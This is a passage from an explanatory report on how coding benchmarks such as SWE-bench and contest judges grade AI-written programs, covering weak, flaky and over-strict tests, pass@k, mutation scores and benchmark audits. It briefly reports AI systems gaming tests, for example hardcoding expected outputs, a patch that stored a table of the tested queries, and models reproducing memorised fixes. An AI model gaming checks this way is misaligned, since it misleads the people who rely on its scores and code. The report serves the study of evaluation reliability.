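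4. The judges time the slowest reference solution that should pass and the fastest one that should be too slow, and set the time limit between the two. The memory limit is usually 2 GB.
5. The grader compiles the candidate and, according to ICPC's *Judging Notes*, starts a new copy of it for each test case.
6. It compares each output with the expected one, word by word, with a tolerance for decimal numbers if the problem needs it. The job problem can have several right answers, so it needs a checker, a program that examines the order itself.
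7. It accepts the candidate if every test passes. Otherwise it reports a compilation error, a crash, an exceeded time limit or a wrong answer.

Contest sites seldom publish their secret tests, so researchers who want to train or evaluate models on contest problems have to make their own. For *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent write generators and another write validators. Each generator computes its random seed from the command that starts it, so the same command produces the same test on any machine. The researchers point out that even professionals need validators, since a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test.

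*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models to write tests. The tests include every possible small input, which covers most simple edge cases, and large random and extreme inputs, which can overflow a number type or expose rounding errors. Other inputs are built to make a slow algorithm take as long as possible. A program that checks every pair of jobs may finish instantly on ten jobs but run for hours on a million, so small tests would never reveal that it is too slow.

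Time limits can make a verdict depend on the programming language. Verhoeff and colleagues do not guarantee that every problem is solvable within its limits in every language, so a Python program can fail where the same algorithm in C++ passes.

Problems with few possible outputs need more tests. If the answer is always yes or no, a program that guesses at random has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. However, a minimal package in Kattis' *Problem Package Format* needs only one secret test case, along with a problem statement, a configuration file, an accepted solution and a validator.

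### Repository tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, in 12 open-source Python projects. From about 90,000 pull requests, they selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the changed tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request, and kept it as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The developers' own fix is the reference solution, or gold patch.

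A test can behave in four ways when the gold patch goes in, and two of them matter for grading:

| Before the gold patch | After the gold patch | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The candidate must pass it, as evidence that it fixes the issue (fail-to-pass) |
| Passes | Passes | The candidate must pass it, as evidence that it breaks nothing else (pass-to-pass) |
| Fails | Fails | None |
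| Passes | Fails | None |

The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix. To grade its patch, the software described in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* sets up a container with the right version of the project and its dependencies, applies the patch, and runs the tests. A program called a log parser then extracts each test's result from the log. According to *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a candidate patch succeeds only if it applies cleanly and passes every test in both groups. A benchmark maintainer can also submit the gold patch as a candidate. If the gold patch fails, something is wrong with the task or the environment.

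The square-root program shows how little a candidate can change and still pass. Suppose a user reports that a project's `isqrt`, written as `int(math.sqrt(n))`, gives the wrong answer for 4503599761588224. The developers switch to an exact algorithm and add one test for that number. This becomes the fail-to-pass test, and the six older tests from the first section become pass-to-pass tests. A candidate that only adds a special case returning 67108864 for that input passes all seven tests.

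About 60% of the original SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The median task also has 51 tests of existing behaviour, but these may not cover everything the patch affects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of 500 tasks, runs only the test files that the original developers changed. A candidate patch can therefore pass even if it breaks a distant part of the project.

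### Unstable tests

Some tests, called flaky tests, pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Common causes are operations that finish in an unpredictable order and tests that depend on what earlier tests left behind. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast AI-written fixes run, dropped 87 repository tasks because their tests could not be repeated reliably. Some needed outside services that were no longer reachable, and others left behind database rows or files that interfered with the next run. Many of the 87 tasks would still work for ordinary grading, which does not need to repeat a test within the same process.

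A flaky test can cause a false reject. Researchers can also mislabel it when they build the benchmark. If a test fails at random 20% of the time, and they run it once before applying the gold patch and once after, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that it fails and then passes. It would then look like a test of the fix, and every candidate would have a 20% chance of failing it.

Rerunning the tests on unchanged code exposes the flaky tests that fail most often. Ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing a test that fails 20% of the time, but rarer failures are much harder to catch. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the test suite of Qiskit, a quantum-computing library, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. Of 27,026 tests, 62 were flaky, with a median failure probability of 0.0009. Three reruns would expose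 a test with that failure probability only about 0.3% of the time. Such a test would also cause only one false reject in about 1,100 gradings, so the flaky tests that are hardest to find each cause the fewest false rejects.

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness also depends on where and when the tests run. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an extreme case in the Consul repository. Three runs during an unstable period identified 225 flaky tests, while ten runs during a calmer period identified only 120. About 96% of the verdicts that a change had broken something in Consul were false, and the study excluded the repository.

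A grader could rerun every failed test and accept the program if any run passes. This reduces false rejections but also accepts more programs with intermittent bugs. A program that fails a test half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing it at least once in three runs.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Software engineers call this an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. For a few small inputs, a person can work out the answer by hand, as with `isqrt(15) == 3`. SWE-bench uses assertions that a project's developers wrote, so it relies on their understanding of what the code should do.

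A reference program can supply answers for any number of inputs, but it may be wrong. For this reason, Endoh could not at first rule out an error in AtCoder's expected outputs. One safeguard is to compare a fast program with a slow, simple one that tries every possibility. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model invent new problems, they kept a problem only if its fast and brute-force solutions agreed on all the tests. Even so, only 94% of the problems they kept were correct. The same model wrote the problem statement and both solutions, so one misunderstanding could affect all three.

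A checker can often judge an output without knowing the answer in advance. For the job problem, it confirms that every job appears exactly once and that no job comes before one it depends on. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, instructs a language model to write checkers that verify the output without comparing it with a reference.

Property-based testing applies the same idea to generated inputs. The programmer states a property that every output must have, and a library tries to find an input that violates it. With Hypothesis, a Python library, a test of the square root could be:

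```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=2**53 - 1))
def test_isqrt(n):
    r = isqrt(n)
    assert r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
```

The last line is the Lean specification from the first section, but the test checks it for only one `n` at a time.

A property-based test that checks a weaker property can miss a bug entirely. When `n` increases by 1, the integer square root either stays the same or increases by 1. The faulty program also follows this rule for every `n` below $2^{53}$, because its only error is that its output increases one input too early, so a test of the rule would pass however many of these inputs it tried.

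### Why the tests are hidden

A programmer who can see all the tests can pass them by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of implementing the algorithm. An AI system can also pass them in a less blatant way, by revising its program until the visible tests pass and stopping there even if other inputs still fail.

Visible examples are still useful because they clarify format and meaning where the problem statement is unclear. Contest problems usually have a few simple public tests for this purpose and a larger private set that determines the verdict (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*). In repository tasks, the project's existing tests are visible but the new ones are hidden.

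*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) assigns the tests for each of its 185 Python tasks alternately to a public group and a hidden group. The model sees the public tests and gets one chance to repair its first program if that program fails any of them. The final program must then pass every hidden test. The benchmark has 799 public tests and 898 hidden ones.

Verdicts also reveal information, because someone who can submit without limit can try small changes and see which ones the grader accepts. ICPC discourages this by adding 20 minutes to a team's time for most rejected attempts at a problem the team later solves.

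### pass@k

A language model can write a different program each time it attempts a problem, so a single attempt gives a noisy score. HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short Python problems, uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently written programs passes the tests. If each program passes with probability q, then pass@k is $1-(1-q)^k$.

The true q is unknown. Researchers therefore generate n programs, with n at least k, and count the number c that pass. The standard estimate for one problem is

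$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failing programs. If fewer than k programs failed, the fraction is zero and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 programs from 10, and 21 ways to choose 5 from the 7 that failed. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

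The standard formula is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true value, for every q. Putting c/n in place of q instead gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, but this method's estimates are too low on average. Suppose q = 0.5 and k = 2, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and only two programs are generated. The probability that neither passes is 0.25, that exactly one passes is 0.5, and that both pass is 0.25. Substituting c/n gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.625. The standard formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75.

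A high pass@k does not mean that a user would get a working program, because the user may have no hidden tests to pick a correct program out of the k attempts. A larger k also gives a weak grader more chances to accept a wrong program. If a grader accepts each wrong program with an independent probability of 2%, a model that never solves the problem would still have a pass@100 of about 87%.

### The chance of missing a bug

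Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of its possible inputs, and the tests are n inputs chosen independently and at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a program that passes every test. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the program would pass n random tests in a row less than 5% of the time. So if a program passes 1,000 random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.3% of inputs. This assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs of interest and that the oracle is right.

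Terry Reedy, replying to Angelico, worked out that below $2^{53}$ the square-root program can fail only on numbers one less than a perfect square. By the rounding argument in the first section, it fails on every such number $m^2-1$ with m from 67,108,865 to 94,906,265. That makes 27,797,401 failing inputs out of about 9 quadrillion, or roughly 3 in a billion.

| Uniform random tests | Chance that all of them miss the bug |
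|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.7% |
| 100 million | 73% |
| 1 billion | 4.6% |

A million tests without a failure would justify the claim that the failure rate p is below 3 in a million. That claim is true, but the limit is about a thousand times the real rate. Whether the remaining risk matters depends on who chooses the inputs. The bug would almost never appear in a program that receives random numbers, but an attacker who chose the inputs could trigger it every time.

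One test at $67108865^2-1$ catches the bug. A tester who suspected only that inputs just below perfect squares cause trouble could find it with random tests. If m is a random whole number from 1 to 94,906,265, the input $m^2-1$ exposes the bug about 29% of the time, so ten such tests miss it only about 3% of the time. Other sensible choices miss the bug, such as testing every input up to a billion or testing the largest input below $2^{53}$, which is not next to a perfect square.

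*STADS* (2018) proposes a different way to judge the remaining risk in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. It estimates the probability that the next input will take a new path through the code, and treats this as an upper limit on the probability of finding a new vulnerability. In one of its examples, the estimate after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million. The limit holds only if new bugs lie on new paths. `int(math.sqrt(n))` has no branches, so correct and incorrect answers come from the same path, and the estimate would not reflect the risk of this bug.

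Luo and colleagues calculated how few tests would be enough if chosen perfectly. For each problem they made a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and entered 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The table's rank, r, is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. The r tests in such a set reject every program in the table. Every other column is a combination of those r columns, so a program that passed all r tests would have passed every other test too, but each program in the table failed at least one.

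In the final collection of 877 contest problems, the average rank was about 11. Choosing those 11 tests requires a larger suite that already catches the wrong programs. If no existing test reveals a program's bug, its row contains only zeros, like the row of a correct program.

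## Incorrect programs that pass the tests

A wrong program can pass a hidden test suite without tampering with the grader if no test triggers its fault. Researchers building automatic bug-fixing tools encountered this problem well before language models wrote code. They called patches that passed the tests "plausible", and many of these were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites two studies from 2015. Matias Martinez and colleagues examined 84 plausible patches for Java bugs by hand and found that only 11 were correct. Zichao Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they studied amounted to deleting the functionality in question.

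The same thing happened with HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. In 2023 the EvalPlus project enlarged its tests about 80-fold, partly by altering existing inputs, such as by removing or repeating an item in a list. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger tests lowered pass rates by 15–20% on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar benchmark. Strengthening tests is harder for repository tasks, because the test writer has to know which part of a large project to call and how to set it up.

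### Coverage and mutation score

Software engineers have two common measures of how thorough a test suite is. Here is a corrected version of the square-root program, which is exact for every `n` below $2^{53}$ because in that range the rounded square root is never too small and at most 1 too large:

```python
def isqrt(n):
    r = int(math.sqrt(n))
    if r * r > n:
        r = r - 1
    return r
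```

Line coverage is the share of the relevant lines that the tests execute. The six tests from the first section execute three of the four lines in the body, so their coverage is 75%. They never reach `r = r - 1`, because the computed square root is correct for all six inputs. A tester who sees this will look for an input that reaches the line, such as 4503599761588224.

To get a mutation score, a tester makes altered copies of a correct program, called mutants, and counts how many of them fail at least one test:

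$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail a test}}{\text{mutants that behave differently from the original}}$$

Some alterations change nothing. Replacing `r * r > n` with `r * r >= n + 1` gives an equivalent program, which no fair test could reject, so the tester leaves it out of the count. Three mutants that do behave differently are:

| Alteration | Six original tests | With a seventh test, at 4503599761588224 |
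|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Fails | Fails |
| `r - 1` becomes `r - 2` | Passes | Fails |
| The condition becomes `n == 4503599761588224` | Passes | Passes |

The seventh test raises coverage from 75% to 100% and the mutation score from 1/3 to 2/3. The last mutant still passes even though the tests execute every line, because it is wrong only on inputs that the tests don't include. High coverage means that the tests ran the code, but it is weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake in it.

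Many current test suites are weak. Li and colleagues found gaps in the tests of 211 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the developers' tests executed only 40.8% of the lines of code around the reference solution. Adding new tests raised the figure to 51.6%.

Luo and colleagues turned their tables of wrong programs into TC-Bench, a benchmark for programming contest tests. Like a mutation score, it measures the share of wrong programs that a test suite rejects, but its programs are real submissions chosen to fail in different ways. Even the best automatic methods for writing tests rejected only about 60% of them. CodeAssay has fewer than five hidden tests per task on average. If those were random inputs, passing five of them would show with 95% confidence only that a program fails on less than about 45% of inputs, so a suite that small has to rely on carefully chosen tests.

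### Early checks of SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues measured how often a patch that passes SWE-bench Verified breaks something covered by a test file the benchmark does not run. They took 877 passing patches from three AI tools and ran all of each project's test files. To exclude flaky tests, they reran the reference solution 20 times on any test that exposed a difference, and they ignored tests of coding style. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data. It passed the tests for its own task but failed an existing test of the matching decoder.

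Wang and colleagues then had a language model try to write tests on which a patch and the reference solution would give different results. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A patch that differs from the reference solution may still be correct, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the behaviour on which the two programs differed.

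The researchers estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting only the certain errors. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Much of the disagreement among later studies comes from how they treat these undecided patches.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for two subsets of SWE-bench. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases in which a submitted patch and the reference solution gave different results. They confirmed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks.

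Weak tests and a faulty log parser both let wrong patches pass. The new tests exposed 92 of the wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, and repairing the parser exposed 79, with a small overlap. The parser made errors when a test's log entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. More than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had at least one such error in their lists of required tests.

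### How SWE-ABS builds stronger tests

In 2026 a team with the same lead author went much further. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks. One of the tasks is to change how Django passes a database password to a PostgreSQL command-line program. The issue asks for the password to go into an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. The core of the reference solution is:

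```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Environment variables must be strings, so the reference solution converts the password with `str()`. The developers' test uses only the password `'secret'`, which is already a string. Twenty-five AI-written patches left out the conversion and passed. The SWE-ABS procedure has five steps:

1. **Write more tests.** GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the developers' tests, and writes new tests. It then reviews them for details that a different correct fix need not share, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes those tests more general.
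2. **Find the relevant lines.** A technique called program slicing starts from the lines that the patch changed and follows the variables in both directions. Here it would go back to the line that sets `passwd` and forward to the call that uses `env`. To keep the slice small, the search stays inside the same function or class.
3. **Fill gaps in coverage.** The software measures which of these lines the tests execute, and GPT-5 writes tests for the rest. This does not help with the missing `str()`, because a test with the password `'secret'` already executes that line.
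4. **Create mutants.** GPT-5 writes up to two patches per task that are subtly wrong but pass the existing tests. In the password task, a natural mutant is the reference solution without `str()`. Three language-model judgments, by majority vote, decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently.
5. **Write tests against the mutants.** GPT-5 looks for a test that the reference solution passes and the mutant fails. An integer password works, because the reference solution converts it to a string and the mutant does not.

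Yu and colleagues checked the judgments in the fourth step against people's on 100 mutants, and they agreed on 98.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. All 30 agents changed rank, and the top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

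Much of this came from asking a strong model for more tests, since the tests from that first step already rejected patches in 190 tasks. Filling the gaps in coverage raised the number only to 198, and the mutants then raised it to 251. The small gain from coverage fits the square-root example, in which a program could be wrong even though the tests executed every line.

Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. In one Django task, a "Save as new" button was supposed to depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. The AI-written patch required both permissions, so the button stayed hidden from users who could add records but not change them. No existing test covered such users.

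Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark on which the best agent scored 45.9%. In 97 of those tasks, the new tests rejected patches that had passed the original tests. Scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Whether the new tests are too strict

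A model that writes tests while looking at the reference solution may turn incidental details of that solution into requirements. The password task may be an example. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention non-string passwords. A careful programmer might have converted the value anyway, but it is debatable whether a patch without the conversion fails to do what the issue asked.

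A task from pytest, a testing tool, is a clearer example. Pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The reference solution fixed the crash and also happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters. One of the new tests required at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a correct fix with a higher limit.

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found over-strict ones in 53. They corrected these before calculating their main results. If those 53 tasks are left out, so that the results don't depend on the corrections, the tests still reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, or 15.2% of the total, and the average fall in scores is 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

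The automatic safeguard is weaker than the manual one. Some of GPT-5's mutants turn out to be equivalent to the reference solution, and if a new test rejects one of these, GPT-5 loosens the test. But GPT-5 makes these mutants by altering the reference solution, so they vary less than the fixes that different programmers write. The equivalent mutant that Yu and colleagues give as an example differs from the reference solution only by a missing comment. A test that accepts that mutant could still reject a correct fix with a different design.

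The manual check also depends on how people settle unclear cases. Wang and colleagues could not reach a decision on two-thirds of the patches they examined, whereas Yu and colleagues sorted every task's tests into legitimate and over-strict. Wang and colleagues would therefore probably have left undecided some of the patches that Yu and colleagues count as wrong.

### Why the counts differ

STING, Li and colleagues' system, has stricter rules for keeping a test. It starts by altering each reference solution with 32 mechanical rules for small changes, such as replacing `==` with `!=`. GPT-5-mini writes ten more variants per task. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered program passed all the existing tests.

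That 77% is a share of tasks, so it cannot be compared with the share of AI-written patches that are wrong. A task counts if even one program survives, and GPT-5-mini was given the tests and told to write programs likely to pass them. Its variants survived in 380 tasks, compared with only 50 for those made by the mechanical rules. Some survivors may also be equivalent to the reference solution despite the filters, which would make the figure too high.

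Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks to see what the tests had missed. In 43 of them, the tests used too few inputs. For example, a fix passed several security settings to a database program, but the test checked only one value of one setting. In 15 tasks, the tests skipped one of the paths that the fix had changed. In 13, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result, such as the contents of a page object but not its type. The remaining 6 depended on the surrounding environment, including the password task, whose test never ran on a computer where `PGPASSWORD` already had a value.

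STING then writes tests that the reference solution passes and a surviving variant fails. Each test may use only the program's public functions. It must still pass after the software rewrites the reference solution in ways that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A language model then screens out tests that look too closely tied to the reference solution. These filters removed 23% of the candidate tests and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, about 8.5% of those that had previously passed. Li and colleagues read 66 of the rejected patches and found at most one doubtful rejection.

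Both SWE-ABS and STING graded submissions from the public leaderboard, and Yu and colleagues also ran the UTBoost tests. For four agents it is therefore possible to compare all three sets of new tests on the same submissions:

| Agent | Original score | With UTBoost tests | With STING tests | With SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 76.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
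| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The patches are the same in every column, so the differences come from the tests. UTBoost used an older model and found inadequate tests in only 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. STING covered 211 tasks but discarded any test that seemed to depend on how the reference solution was written. SWE-ABS used a stronger model, rejected patches in 251 tasks, and relied more on people to find over-strict tests afterwards.

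None of these numbers is the true rate of false accepts, because a test suite can miss bugs, which makes the figure too low, or have over-strict tests, which make it too high. The 7.8% that Wang and colleagues found by running the projects' own tests is the hardest to dispute, because the developers wrote those tests before any AI system attempted the tasks. It is probably too low, since the developers' tests also miss bugs. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong by hand, half had passed all of the developers' tests.

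### What project maintainers would accept

Researchers can also ask a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review AI-written code instead of writing more tests for it. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of this kind in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks without being told whether a person or an AI system had written them. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

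The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written reference solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. Standards vary between reviewers and change over time, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human-written solutions, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

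Only some of these rejections indicate false accepts, because a maintainer considers more than whether a program works. METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, and a better test suite could in principle have caught those. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. If a benchmark is supposed to measure only whether the issue is resolved, these working changes should pass.

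The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 produced changes whose only fault was poor code quality on many tasks that the earlier model had failed outright. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. The "half" in METR's headline result therefore can't be used as the share of passing programs that do the wrong thing.

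The objections also went beyond finishing touches. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written solutions met that standard. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half of their test scores, although maintainers may have marked changes down for style here too.

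The conditions differed from ordinary review in ways that could affect the result. Maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the old fixes. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their code. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It warns against reading benchmark scores too literally, and does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

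The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a measure of frontier models, partly because OpenAI's audits found that its tests also reject correct programs.

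## Correct programs that fail, and answers that leak

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

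The auditors took the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict because they required implementation details that a correct program need not have. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

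The 59.4% error rate covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Some of those 362 probably have faults too, but mostly tests that accept wrong programs. Such tests would have helped o3 pass and so kept the task out of the sample, whereas tests that reject most correct programs would have made o3 fail and put the task in it.

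### Tests written for one patch

One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue complaining that its diagram generator ignored type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import but the issue does not mention. If a candidate handles type hints correctly without creating a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

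Another task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds solutions of $x^n = a$ modulo $p$. The developers fixed three issues with the function in one pull request, but the task description covers only one of them, a missing solution at $x = 0$. The hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

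The pylint and SymPy developers' tests were fine for their own projects, where they only had to accept the program in the same pull request. Suppose the developers who fixed `isqrt` had put the exact algorithm in a helper function called `_exact_root` and tested the helper directly. The test would protect their project, but as a grader it would reject a candidate that corrected `isqrt` in place.

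SWE-bench's selection rule does not filter out such tests, because a test that imports a function created only by the reference solution will always fail before that solution is applied and pass afterwards. Running the reference solution as a check does not catch them either, since it uses the names the tests expect.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. The benchmark's designers had tried to prevent this kind of fault. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that human experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task because the original commit messages were often incomplete.

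In July OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

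The written requirements also introduced faults. One task is to write a function that prints entries of a table of contents. The instructions specify the exact spacing, and their example begins with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two. A solution that follows the instructions exactly therefore fails.

Scale AI later repaired the benchmark with Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 223 of those, the only specific change was to grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests, so 480 is not a count of tasks that gave wrong verdicts. The category closest to OpenAI's complaint, tests of unstated requirements, has 141 tasks.

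Many of these needed only an added sentence. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required `Sample`, but the instructions led systems to return `Sample.app`. No system had solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

Adding requirements can make a strict test fair, but the added text can also give away the solution. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions did this, including one that specified which block of code to edit. They required instructions to state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. After each edit to meet this rule, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new instructions, and the team kept the edit only if that program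 passed. They dropped a task if its tests depended on how the original developers happened to write the code.

### Whether strict or lenient tests are the bigger problem

An independent audit that relied on Claude's analysis of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task is to change NodeBB, a web forum, so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so a program that still requires one would pass.

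The two audits selected tasks differently. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could miss lenient tests, which tend to produce passes. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter left unflagged, whereas a random sample includes such tasks. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers found more leniency than the agents did, naming poor test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

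They may also have counted different things. The share of tasks with weak tests, like the 77% that Li and colleagues found, differs from the share of passing programs that are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong programs that pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired benchmark. One of these programs replaced a query rewriter with a table of the 16 queries in the tests, and a model that cannot see the tests is unlikely to write such a program.

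Datacurve, a startup that sells its own benchmark work, measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misgrade programs. According to VentureBeat, ten model configurations attempted 30 random tasks three times each, and a language model judged whether each program was correct. The tests wrongly rejected 24% and wrongly accepted 8.5%. VentureBeat adds these figures to get an error rate of about a third, which makes sense only if both are shares of all attempts. In that case, the tests rejected more than 24% of the correct programs.

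If these results hold, lenient tests could be the most common fault in the tasks even though false rejects are the most common error in the verdicts. The evidence about false rejects is weak because it comes from only 30 tasks and relies on an AI judge. Datacurve also published it to promote a competing benchmark.

### Fixes in the training data

Hidden tests are meant to grade a program that the model works out for itself. But the tasks come from popular public projects, and companies train models on public code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found that more than 85% of the source projects in six bug-fixing benchmarks appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. For more than half of the tasks, the fix is still in the project's code. A model trained on a recent copy of Django may therefore have been exposed to the repaired function many times, even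 if the model's developers excluded the benchmark from the training data.

To test whether models could reproduce the fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference solution and could have leaked it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. All three models reproduced some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Given only the identifier of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash described the problem and gave the exact change to a regular expression that fixed it.

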